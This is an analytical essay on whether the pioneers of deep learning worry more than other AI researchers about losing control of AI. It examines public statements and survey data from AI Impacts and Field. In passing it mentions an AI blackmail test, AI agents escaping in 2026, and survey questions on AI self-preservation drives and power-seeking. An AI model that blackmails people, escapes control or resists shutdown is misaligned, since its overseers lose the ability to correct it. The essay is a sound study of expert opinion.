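Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. When the award was announced in March 2025, Barto criticised how companies deploy AI, saying they release it to millions of people without proper safeguards. Sutton argued in a 2023 talk on "AI succession" that people should prepare for machines to succeed them rather than resist it. He therefore expects an outcome that Hinton would consider a catastrophe, but it doesn't worry him. A survey that covered only how likely he thinks it is could easily misclassify him as worried.

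John Hopfield, who devised an influential neural network in 1982 and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with Hinton, holds views closer to those of Hinton and Bengio. He signed the March 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems. After the Nobel announcement, he said he found it unnerving that nobody understood the technology well enough to know its limits. In the spring of 2023, Jürgen Schmidhuber said that fears of AI were misplaced and that most AI research aims to make people's lives longer and easier.

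Ilya Sutskever signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI in May 2023. That July, he and Jan Leike, then his colleague at OpenAI, announced a research programme on controlling AI much more intelligent than people. They warned that such AI could lead to human extinction and that nobody yet had a way to control it.

These remarks by Barto, Sutton, Hopfield, Schmidhuber and Sutskever date from 2023 to 2025. They support little more than a rough classification, because a founder's position can quickly become out of date, as Bengio's did when he changed his mind.

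Andrew Ng is a borderline pioneer. He co-founded Google Brain, the company's deep-learning group, in 2011 and did early work there using large neural networks for image recognition just before the boom, but the methods were already decades old. In *Existential Risk?*, a letter written a week after the extinction statement, Ng (2023) said he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He named bias, inaccurate outputs, lost jobs and concentrated power as real risks. He also promised to talk to people who disagreed, out of respect for Hinton and Bengio.

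Three years later, on the Las Vegas stage with Hinton, Ng still rejected the story that AI is becoming a separate species that could take over. One of his reasons was that people have decades of context from conversations and experience that AI lacks, and he sees no plausible way for AI to close that gap for many decades. This is a claim about what AI will be able to do, so rapid progress could prove him wrong, though it couldn't prove Sutton wrong.

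Fei-Fei Li made the boom possible with ImageNet, but she contributed the data, not the networks, so whether she counts as a founder depends on whether the term refers to the method or the industry. At the same event she acknowledged the cybersecurity risks, called AI a tool and asked for "science, not science fiction" in the debate. She also wants education and policy to ease the transition for workers. Her position is far from Hinton's, though these remarks don't argue in detail against the risk of losing control of AI.

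Stuart Russell worries about loss of control, but he made his name in other parts of AI, so he doesn't count as a deep-learning pioneer. Counting him as one because he is senior and worried would assume the pattern that the count is meant to test.

### How the answer depends on the list

To limit that kind of selection, the lists below follow rules that don't refer to anyone's opinions. The first includes only the 2018 Turing Award laureates. The second includes everyone who won the award for neural networks or reinforcement learning from 2018 to 2024. The third adds Hopfield, Schmidhuber, Sutskever, Ng and Li, whose work by 2012 helped found deep learning or made its success possible. A person counts as worried only if they have publicly treated loss of control as a serious danger. Fears about misuse, jobs, concentrated power or careless releases don't count.

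| Person | Main contribution | Worried about loss of control? | Another stated concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Neural networks | Yes | Misuse, jobs |
| Bengio | Neural networks | Yes | Misuse, threats to democracy |
| LeCun | Neural networks | No | Concentration of power |
| Barto | Reinforcement learning | Not clearly | Careless deployment |
| Sutton | Reinforcement learning | No | |
| Hopfield | Neural networks | Yes | |
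| Schmidhuber | Neural networks | No | |
| Sutskever | AlexNet | Yes | |
| Ng | Large-scale deep learning | No | Jobs, concentration of power |
| Li | ImageNet | No | Effects on jobs and education |

| Rule | People | Worried | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 Turing laureates | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| Turing laureates for neural networks or reinforcement learning, 2018–2024 | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| Wider list | 10 | 4 | 40% |

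With these classifications, a majority of founders are worried under the first rule and a minority under the other two. Counting Barto as worried raises the share to 60% under the second rule and 50% under the third. Leaving Ng and Li off the wider list also raises the third share to 50%. If Barto and Sutton are then left off too, because reinforcement learning is treated as a separate subject, four of the remaining six are worried, which is 67% again.

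The answer depends more on the definition of worry than on any of these. If fear of concentrated power counted, all three 2018 laureates, including LeCun, would be worried about AI. That would be true, but it would hide the disagreement people have in mind when they compare the three.

The founders disagree with one another, whichever reasonable version of the list is used. Roughly half share Hinton and Bengio's concern about control. That could still be a higher proportion than among newer researchers, but finding out would require asking them the same question.

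### A study of six interviews

Bojić made the most systematic comparison of the three 2018 laureates. He took two long interviews with each man and coded every passage about risk under 48 headings, grouped into seven themes, one of which covered superintelligence, extinction and alignment. Hinton's interviews had 28 passages on that theme. LeCun's had five, none of which endorsed the risk of extinction. Bengio referred to extinction or to the replacement of humanity ten times.

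Bojić rated a theme "high" if a man's two interviews contained more than 15 passages on it. He doesn't appear to have adjusted for the length of the interviews, though a longer interview gives a person more chances to mention a subject. The bias probably works against the finding here, since one of LeCun's interviews lasted more than two and a half hours and still yielded few passages. A more serious problem is that interviewers choose the questions. Someone invited to explain his warnings will talk about danger more than someone invited to discuss his research, whatever each privately believes.

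The study was also meant to compare a recent interview with an older one for each man, but both of LeCun's came from 2024. Only one person coded the passages, so there is no measure of whether a second coder would have sorted them the same way. Bojić acknowledges that his judgement may have affected the coding and that he deliberately chose three elite experts.

His sample shows that the laureates disagree, which is also clear from almost any of their recent interviews. But three people are too few to show what founders in general think. The sample also includes no newer researchers to compare them with, so it can't show whether founders worry more.

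### Which founders make the news?

In Bojić's list of interviews, all four titles for Hinton and Bengio describe the guest as a godfather or forefather of AI, while neither of LeCun's does. The four include "Why a Forefather of AI Fears the Future" and a BBC title about human extinction. Such titles could also lead an audience to associate founding AI with fearing it, though six titles chosen by one researcher prove little about the press as a whole.

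A warning from someone who helped create a technology makes a better story than a warning from a stranger or a founder's assurance that things are going fine. Suppose four of ten founders are worried and give 12 interviews a year each, while the other six give three each. The worried founders would give 48 of the 66 interviews, so someone judging by the interviews would think that 73% of founders were worried, when the real figure was 40%.

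Politicians can repeat the effect. In 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's 29-year-old chief AI officer, warned that people might lose control of AI that improves itself. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* covered the reaction. It included a recent warning from Hinton, "often called the 'godfather of AI'", and quoted Senator Bernie Sanders, who had also cited Hinton. A reader could easily have remembered the story as another warning from a founder, although the news was that a much younger man was worried.

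The press also uses the label "godfather" for people who aren't worried. Fortune used it in its October headline about LeCun's "zero concerns", and again in May in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’* (Angelo, 2026). LeCun dislikes the label. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports that he joked at a conference that summer that in New Jersey, a godfather works for the mafia.

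A founder who contradicts the other two also makes news, so the public is least likely to hear about founders with no firm position. In 2023 VentureBeat described four "godfathers", with Hinton and Bengio on one side and LeCun and Ng on the other. That is fairer than presenting only Hinton and Bengio, but it leaves out anyone who, like Barto, worries about how companies behave and has said little about whether machines will take over.

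## What do other AI researchers think, and does seniority matter?

We need to know how worried other researchers are to tell whether the founders are unusually worried. The best source on other researchers' views is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run it since 2016 among people who publish at leading AI venues. The latest round went out in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

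The median respondent gave a 10% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results. Across the three versions of the question that AI Impacts used, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

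A p(doom) of 10% is therefore an ordinary opinion among the researchers who responded, which suggests that many of the two alarmed founders' colleagues also see some danger.

The respondents had all published in 2023 at one of six venues. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 replies remained. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably contains too few researchers from the companies that build the most powerful models, because those companies now publish less at such venues. The answers were 21 months old when they appeared, so they predate all the events of 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face.

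### The questions behind the percentages

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the largest round, held in October 2023. The researchers looked for everyone who had published in 2022 at five AI conferences or in one journal, and found about 20,000 email addresses. They offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, and got 2,778 responses, from 15% of the working addresses.

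The median respondent had spent five years in the area of AI they had worked in longest, so they started there in about 2018. Some had probably worked in another area first, but most are likely newer researchers, so the overall results are a reasonable stand-in for newcomers' opinions.

Each person answered two questions about catastrophe. For the first, they assumed that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist one day, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction). For the second, each person received one of three versions of a direct question about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. They estimated the chance that AI advances would cause it (the general version), that it would happen because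 people couldn't control advanced AI (the control version), or that AI advances would cause it within 100 years (the 100-year version).

| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI turns out extremely bad | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, general | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, through lack of control | 661 | 10% | 51% |
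| Extinction or disempowerment, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The medians make the differences look larger than they are. People usually answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few answers change. The median was 5% on the general question, where 47% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 10% on the control question, where 51% did.

The same thing happened between 2023 and 2024. The median answer to the general question doubled from 5% to 10%, but for the three direct questions combined, the share who gave at least 10% rose only from about 47% to 51%.

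Summaries of these results often mention only extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, reports a mean "extinction risk" of 14.4% within 100 years, although the question also covered permanent disempowerment.

### Giving 10% and being worried

Many respondents were optimistic overall but still saw a substantial probability of catastrophe. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

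Grace and colleagues also asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make people most optimistic about humanity's future. Of those asked, 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current pace, and 39% a faster one. Among all respondents, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, something like extinction. If those asked about pace were typical, at least a fifth of researchers must have seen that much risk and still preferred AI to advance at its current speed or faster.

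These respondents differ from Bengio, who considers even a 1% chance unacceptable, in how they would act on a probability.

The respondents were also sceptical of other people's fears. When asked to what extent concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, 44% answered "to a large extent" and 11% "almost entirely". Someone can think a catastrophe has a 10% chance and still think most people who talk about it are confused.

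In 2023, Hooker said that most AI researchers are not highly concerned about existential risk, while Grace and colleagues conclude that concern about it is widespread in the field. Both can be right, because a researcher can put the risk at 5% or 10% without being highly concerned.

Many researchers feared losing control of AI, but they also worried about other risks. Of eleven possible scenarios for the next thirty years, they worried most about the spread of false information, which 86% said deserved substantial or extreme concern. Manipulation of public opinion came next at 79%. The two scenarios in which AI systems have the wrong goals ranked seventh and tenth by extreme concern, though more than 30% of researchers thought each deserved at least substantial concern.

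### Does the wording produce the numbers?

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods explains that everyone who finished the survey had to consider outcomes like extinction in two different ways, so the results don't come from one oddly worded question that only part of the sample saw. Of the four wordings used, three produced a median of 5% in 2023 and the other produced 10%.

That is a good answer to the suspicion about a single question, but it doesn't show that wording has no effect, and the results suggest that it has some. Extinction is only one example of an extremely bad outcome, and the question about such outcomes told respondents to assume that HLMI would exist. Their answers to it should therefore have been at least as high as their answers about extinction or disempowerment, but fewer people gave 10% or more. The format may be responsible, because respondents had to divide 100%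 among five outcomes and could give more to the worst one only by giving less to the other four.

A more serious worry about the scale comes from an experiment by Karger and others, cited by Grace and colleagues, in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Those who first saw the odds of various rare events gave far lower estimates. Depending on how the question was asked, estimates differed by up to nearly a millionfold. People who rarely deal with small probabilities may use "5%" to mean "unlikely, but I can't exclude it", and seeing a list of really unlikely events gives them a reason to choose a much smaller number.

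Grace and colleagues accept that the same effect might influence AI researchers, though they think expertise and training in mathematics could reduce it. They also point out that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities, which would be surprising if inexperience with small probabilities were inflating the answers. But people who are already worried may think about the subject more.

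The four AI Impacts wordings can't settle this, because none of them gave respondents such odds to compare with. The absolute numbers therefore deserve little trust. Comparing founders with other researchers is more reliable, because Hinton and Bengio also gave their figures to interviewers who simply asked for a number. If asking this way inflates everyone's answer by a similar factor, the comparison will still show whether the founders are more worried.

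### The 85% who did not answer

*Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) presented the 2023 results on a forum, where a commenter called lilly raised the problem of non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ in opinion from people who don't. The commenter argued that many AI researchers don't seem concerned about AI risk, so they may not have opened the survey, and they would have answered differently if they had.

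AI Impacts had tried to prevent this. The payment gave people with no interest in the subject a reason to take part, and a small trial had shown that it raised the response rate substantially. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Only about 10% of respondents had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so AI-risk advocates did not dominate the sample.

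The organisers also compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Most such characteristics had no significant connection with answers about HLMI, so an imbalance in them would not have changed the results much.

These checks are useful, but they don't directly address lilly's point. Two men of the same age with the same number of citations at the same university can disagree about AI risk, and if only the worried one replies, comparing their characteristics won't reveal the bias. The invitation also hinted at what the survey would cover, because it named some of the organisers and linked to earlier surveys, which had received a lot of publicity.

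The possible damage can be worked out. Let *r* be the response rate, *s* the share of respondents who gave at least 10%, and *q* the share of non-respondents who would have done so. The share among everyone invited is then

*rs* + (1 − *r*)*q*

In 2023, 15% of the researchers invited to take the survey responded, and about 47% of respondents gave a p(doom) of at least 10%. For the true share among everyone invited to be only 25%, about 21% of nonrespondents would have to give such an answer, less than half the rate among respondents. For the true share to be 10%, the figure for nonrespondents would have to be about 3%. The bias would need to be very strong to make a p(doom) of at least 10% rare in the field, but a bias strong enough to halve the share is possible.

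Self-selection can have large effects. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly changed version of the general question to people attending an event on the subject at Harvard University. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for AI researchers in 2023. The audience was not made up of AI researchers and answered more than two years later, so only some of the gap comes from self-selection. But if fear of AI had drawn the AI Impacts respondents to their survey in the same way, their answers should have been closer to the audience's.

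Other surveys give somewhat lower numbers. Grace and colleagues report that the median respondent in a 2019 survey of 524 machine-learning researchers gave a 2% chance to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI, compared with 5% in 2023. In a 2022 survey of computational linguists, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. In a 2022 forecasting study of 59 experts on AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks, the AI experts' median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 3%. The questions differed, but together the surveys suggest that a typical AI researcher would put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at a few per cent, or perhaps 10%, and rarely at zero.

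The only recent poll, by the news site Cybernews in October 2026, asked just 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reported that more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century. That is close to the 41% who gave at least 10% on the 100-year question in 2023, even though AI agents had escaped in the summer before the Cybernews poll.

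Their views on how fast AI should be developed may have changed more. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models and another 15.7% wanted to suspend it for a time. In 2023, 35% had preferred slower progress. But the questions differed, and with 103 respondents each percentage could easily be off by ten points. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, so worry and optimism went together here too.

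### Are senior researchers more worried?

If pioneers worry more because they have been in the field longer, other researchers with long careers should worry more too. Grace and colleagues checked this in 2023 by reporting, for several measures of seniority, how many researchers gave a chance of at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

| Group | Gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome |
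|---|---|
| All participants | 57.8% |
| 100 or more citations | 62.3% |
| 1,000 or more citations | 59.0% |
| 10,000 or more citations | 56.3% |
| Started a PhD by 2018 | 58.8% |
| Started a PhD by 2013 | 58.5% |
| Started a PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
| 5 or more years in current field | 54.4% |
| 10 or more years in current field | 51.4% |
| 20 or more years in current field | 48.0% |

None of the most senior groups was more worried than the participants as a whole. Hinton would belong to the most senior group on every measure, and the participants most like him in these respects were slightly less likely than average to give 5% or more.

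The row for people who had started a PhD by 2013 is closest to the 2012 dividing line. Their figure, 58.5%, is almost the same as the overall one. The figure for everyone else would be about 57.6% if this group made up a quarter of the participants, and 57.1% if it made up half. On this measure, researchers from before and after the boom differ by about one percentage point.

The pattern was different for time in the current field. The longer people had worked in it, the smaller the share who gave 5% or more. Among those with at least 20 years, the share was almost ten percentage points below the overall figure. If the claim about pioneers applied here, we would expect the opposite.

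The two measures can differ. For example, someone who started a PhD in 1995 and moved into language models in 2020 is a veteran by PhD date but a newcomer by time in the field. Perhaps people who change fields late worry more than those who stay. Bao and colleagues found that established researchers were slow to move to deep learning, so the people with 20 years in one field may include many who never took up the technology that alarmed Hinton and Bengio. The survey can't confirm this, and there is also a more mundane explanation.

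Grace and colleagues don't give the size of these groups, and some may be very small. A figure like 48% has a standard error of about five percentage points in a group of 100 people, and about ten in a group of 25. If the group of longest-serving researchers is that small, the drop among them could be mostly chance. The groups also overlap, since anyone with 20 years in the field is counted in the rows for 5 and 10 years too. Three falling numbers in a row are therefore weaker evidence of a trend than they would be from three separate groups.

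The threshold is another limitation, because someone who gives 5% counts the same as someone who gives 60%. If senior researchers were split between the very worried and the completely calm, while newcomers clustered around 5%, this table might show no difference.

Differences in where researchers studied could also hide an effect of seniority. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave a median of 10% on the direct questions about extinction, while those who had studied in Europe or North America gave 5%. If newer researchers are more likely to have studied in Asia, that would raise the newcomers' average and make the veterans look less worried by comparison than they would within a single region.

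Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond to the survey as the average person invited. The senior researchers who did respond answered much like everyone else, so giving them more weight would hardly change the overall result. Those who didn't respond could still think differently.

Respondents' timelines for HLMI didn't vary significantly with seniority either, whether measured by time in the field or by citations. But Grace and colleagues had only 208 and 229 people for these comparisons, and they divided each set into four groups. With about 50 people in a group and opinions that range over decades, the comparisons could miss a difference of several years.

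*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of experts from 2012 and 2013, when hardly anyone could have entered AI because of the boom. The median respondent gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Ten years later, the mostly newer researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave an even chance by 2047. The two surveys reached different groups and worded their questions differently, so the agreement may be partly luck. The results don't support the idea that the older generation of experts, as a whole, expected human-level AI much sooner than later researchers did.

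The evidence is thin, but it counts against the claim that researchers with longer careers tend to worry more. We can't use it to judge the founders of deep learning as a group, because the survey is anonymous and even all ten founders on the wider list would have made up less than half a per cent of the 2,778 respondents.

### How unusual are two worried laureates?

Hinton and Bengio are worried about AI risk, but LeCun is not. One way to judge whether this needs explaining is to ask how often a random sample of three researchers would include at least two who are as worried as Hinton and Bengio.

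Let *p* be the share of researchers whose p(doom) reaches some threshold. The chance that exactly two of the three reach it is 3*p*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *p*), because any one of the three could be the exception, and the chance that all three do is *p*<sup>3</sup>. Together that makes

3*p*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *p*) + *p*<sup>3</sup>

With a threshold of 10%, *p* was 51% in the 2024 survey, which gives about a 51% chance that at least two of three randomly chosen researchers would have a p(doom) of 10% or more. With the lowest share from 2023, 38%, the chance is 32%. The laureates' split could therefore easily arise by chance and would need no explanation.

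With a threshold of 25%, *p* falls to 26% and the result to 17%, which is still about the chance of rolling a six with one die.

The appropriate threshold depends on which of the laureates' estimates one believes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts LeCun's p(doom) at less than 0.01%. With Hinton at his usual 10% to 20% and Bengio at 20%, two of the three reach 10% and none reaches 25%. If one instead accepts Hinton's unadjusted estimate of more than 50%, one of the three reaches 25%, and a random trio would include at least one person who reaches 25% in 59% of cases.

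The highest threshold that both men's estimates could reach is 20%. Somewhere between 26% and 51% of researchers give at least 20%, so a random group of three has between a 17% and 51% chance of including two or more of them.

This treats Hinton's 50% as if it were 20%, which ignores how high his estimate is. A closer match would be a trio with one person at 50% or more and another at 20% or more. Portfolio.hu doesn't report how many researchers reach those levels. If 35% of them gave at least 20%, including 10% who gave at least 50%, a randomly chosen trio would fit that description about 14% of the time, so even a trio much like the real one wouldn't be very surprising.

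Hinton may be further from his colleagues than this suggests. His December 2024 estimate of 10% to 20% covered only human extinction within 30 years, while the AI Impacts questions also count disempowerment and allow at least 100 years. If the yearly risk were constant, his estimate would rise to 30% to 52% over 100 years, compared with a median of 5% for that period in the 2023 survey. Constant risk is a crude assumption, as it was for his other figures, but a 10% estimate from Hinton is plainly more alarming than the same estimate from a respondent who had all of the future in mind.

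Bengio's 2023 estimate of 20% was four times that year's median answer to the general question, but only a little above the mean of 16.2%. The mean was so much higher than the median because some researchers gave very large probabilities. Bengio was more worried than the typical researcher, but many others were similarly worried.

It is therefore fair to say that Hinton and Bengio worry more than the median AI researcher. But three people are too few to show whether this is related to being founders. Even if LeCun agreed with the other two, three randomly chosen researchers would all have a p(doom) of at least 10% in 13% of cases. With ten founders, at least nine would have to reach 10% for the probability of a chance result to fall below the usual threshold of 5%.

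Four of the ten founders on the wider list treat loss of control as a serious danger. That is a smaller share than the 51% of ordinary researchers who gave a probability of at least 10%, but the two figures measure different things, because founders counted only if they had said publicly that they were worried, while the researchers answered anonymously.

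## Does knowing more about alignment explain the difference?

Krueger thinks many AI researchers are calm about AI risk because they have never properly encountered the arguments for worry. On this view, someone who believes that people can always switch off a misbehaving machine has probably not heard why a capable system might stop them, and would worry more after hearing the argument. This explanation appeals to worried people because it lets them disagree with much of their field without saying that their colleagues considered the arguments and judged badly.

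Knowledge of alignment can explain the gap between founders and newer researchers only if founders know the arguments better and knowing them makes people worry more. Founders probably don't know them better. Hinton and Bengio made their names in machine learning, not alignment research, and Bengio had known the central arguments for years before they worried him. LeCun answers the arguments in detail and rejects their conclusion. A researcher who started in 2018 entered the field after Bostrom's book had made the subject famous. It is easier to study whether knowledge makes people worry.

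### What 111 AI experts knew

Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts what they knew about alignment and what they thought of the danger. He emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) answered. Most of the people he invited had published at NeurIPS, but he also wrote to about 100 doctoral students and about 20 contacts on LinkedIn. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship programme in which Field did the study.

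Participants rated how well they knew four ideas from alignment research, on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The ideas were the alignment problem, instrumental convergence, scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check), and coherent extrapolated volition (a proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed).

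| Idea | Knew at most the name | Knew it fairly well or well |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

The paper's abstract says that only 21% had "heard of" instrumental convergence, but in the results, 21% is the share who knew it fairly well or well. More than 37% had heard of it, since 37% knew it at least a little and some of the remaining 63% knew the name.

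Field also asked about four ideas from ordinary machine learning. Everybody knew what a machine-learning algorithm was, but 41% had never heard of Markov random fields, a family of statistical models, or knew only the name. This doesn't mean they don't understand machine learning. Researchers know the vocabulary of their own specialty, and most of them don't specialize in alignment.

People can also grasp an argument without knowing its name. Just over half of the participants (51%) agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge by themselves in sufficiently advanced AI. This is close to the idea of instrumental convergence, but at most 37% knew that term even a little. Some of those who agreed must therefore have reached the idea without knowing the term.

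Participants rated this statement and eight others from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI (artificial general intelligence) meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Safety researchers, mean | Academics, mean | Industry, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
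| Some AIs may have welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
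| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers differ a lot from the others on several rows, but there were very few of them. There were probably seven, since their means are all multiples of one-seventh (1.57 is 11/7, for example). If one of them had answered a point higher, the group's mean would have risen by 0.14.

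Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought people overstate them, at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both. The AI Impacts survey showed the same mixture of views.

Field sorts the opinions into two world views. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" expect it to have no goals of its own, think they can turn it off, consider the risks overstated and want AGI sooner. People who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" expect it to have drives for self-preservation and want more caution. The answers were consistent with this division, as participants who wanted AGI soon gave the statement about turning AIs off an average rating of 3.4, while those who never wanted anyone to build it gave 1.8.

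But opinions can be correlated without dividing people into two camps, just as height and weight are correlated without dividing people into a small type and a large type. Most participants may have been somewhere in the middle, which is consistent with the averages for academics and industry researchers, mostly close to 3.

### A correlation of −0.23

According to Field, participants who knew less about alignment also tended to be less worried. He concludes that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. His main statistic is a correlation of −0.23 between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated.

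A correlation of 0 means that two answers are unrelated in a straight-line sense, and one of −1 means that each exactly predicts the other in the opposite direction. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one answer that goes along with the other:

(−0.23)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 0.05

Familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the differences in opinion. Opinions on the statement, given on a scale from 1 to 5, had a standard deviation of 1.19 points, so a participant one standard deviation more familiar with the term than average would answer only about 0.27 points lower.

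With 111 participants, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.40 to −0.05, so familiarity could account for anywhere from almost none of the variation to 16% of it. The interval may need to be wider, because the shares that Field gives for each profession fit 86 people, not 111. If only 86 answered both questions, it would run from −0.42 to −0.02. Field could also have tested 20 such correlations by pairing each of four alignment ideas with each of the five statements he uses to define the two world views. If none of those correlations were real, about one in 20 would still look significant by chance.

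Even if the correlation is real, it could arise because worry leads people to learn about alignment. A researcher who becomes alarmed will start reading about it and soon run into "instrumental convergence", a term that someone who works on image compression might never need. Bengio, for example, did his more serious reading on AI safety after his expectations about AI had begun to change. A survey taken at a single point in time can't distinguish him from someone who became alarmed because of the reading.

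Profession is a likely confounder, meaning that it affects both knowledge and worry. Safety researchers know the vocabulary because their job requires it, and they are also worried, perhaps because worry led them to choose the job. Even a small number of them can produce a correlation across the whole sample.

One can work out how small. Suppose that familiarity made no difference to opinion among safety researchers, and none among everybody else. Let *p* be the share of safety researchers in the sample, and let *d<sub>x</sub>* and *d<sub>y</sub>* be the gaps between them and everybody else in familiarity and in opinion, each measured in standard deviations. The size of the correlation across the sample would then be

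*p*(1 − *p*) × *d<sub>x</sub>* × *d<sub>y</sub>*

About 9% of the participants were safety researchers, and their answers on whether the risks are overstated differed from those of the academics and industry researchers by about 1.5 standard deviations. If the safety researchers also differed from the others by about 1.9 standard deviations in familiarity with the term, that alone would produce the whole correlation of 0.23. One would expect roughly that gap if most safety researchers chose "know it well", since most of the sample knew the term at most by name. Seven or eight people could therefore account for Field's result, even if knowing the term had no connection with worry for anyone else.

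One of his other comparisons holds up a little better. Among participants who knew scalable oversight fairly well or well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. If all 111 answered, the 15% would be about four people out of 26. None of the seven safety researchers could have agreed, because their mean was 1.29. Excluding them leaves four out of 19, or 21%, which is still about half the figure for less familiar participants. Profession may therefore not explain the whole gap, although with 19 people the remaining difference could be chance, and the worried ones may have read about oversight because they were worried.

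The row on self-preservation drives is harder to reconcile with the idea that ignorance explains the academics' calm. Of the academics, 70% knew instrumental convergence at most by name, so if ignorance kept them calm, they should have been much less inclined than safety researchers to accept the argument's conclusion. But the academics averaged 3.35 and the safety researchers 3.71, a gap that means very little with only seven people in one group. The groups differed much more on whether people could turn AIs off, whether AGI was too distant to worry about, and whether existing methods could produce it. The last two are questions about AI progress, which reading more alignment theory wouldn't answer.

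Field also found that the most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with machine-learning and engineering concepts. A sceptic could explain worry the way Field explains calm, by saying that people fear AI because they don't know how it works. The same objections apply, since safety researchers specialise in other subjects and their presence in the sample may create the pattern.

### Researchers who accept the problem

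In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues showed some participants a summary of Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". They then asked how important the problem was, how hard it was, and how valuable it was to work on. Because these participants had just read the argument, unfamiliarity with it cannot explain every answer in the survey.

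Of the respondents, 41% said the argument pointed to a very important problem, and another 13% said it pointed to one of the most important in the field. Most (57%) thought the problem was harder than other problems in AI, including 21% who thought it was much harder. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. Since a majority rated the problem as harder than others, calm researchers are probably not simply unaware that alignment is hard.

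They had more doubts about a later step in the argument, the prediction from instrumental convergence that AI will try to gain power. Many accepted that AI will do what it was asked in ways nobody intended. When asked what at least some of the most advanced AI systems would be like in 2043, 82% thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. But "take actions to attain power" was the only one of the question's eleven traits with a median answer below an even chance. The researchers answered in 2023, before the blackmail test that Hinton cites and the agents' escape in 2026, so some may have changed their minds since.

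Some researchers may also worry more about other risks. Portfolio.hu reports that 72% of survey respondents in 2024 wanted more research on AI safety. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, also reported by Portfolio.hu, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when answering in their own words. Alliancy reported that in the small Cybernews poll of October 2026, 38% saw malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years and 28% chose effects on society such as concentrated power and economic upheaval, with both ranking ahead of alignment. Krueger would see someone who knows about the alignment problem but ranks it third as unworried.

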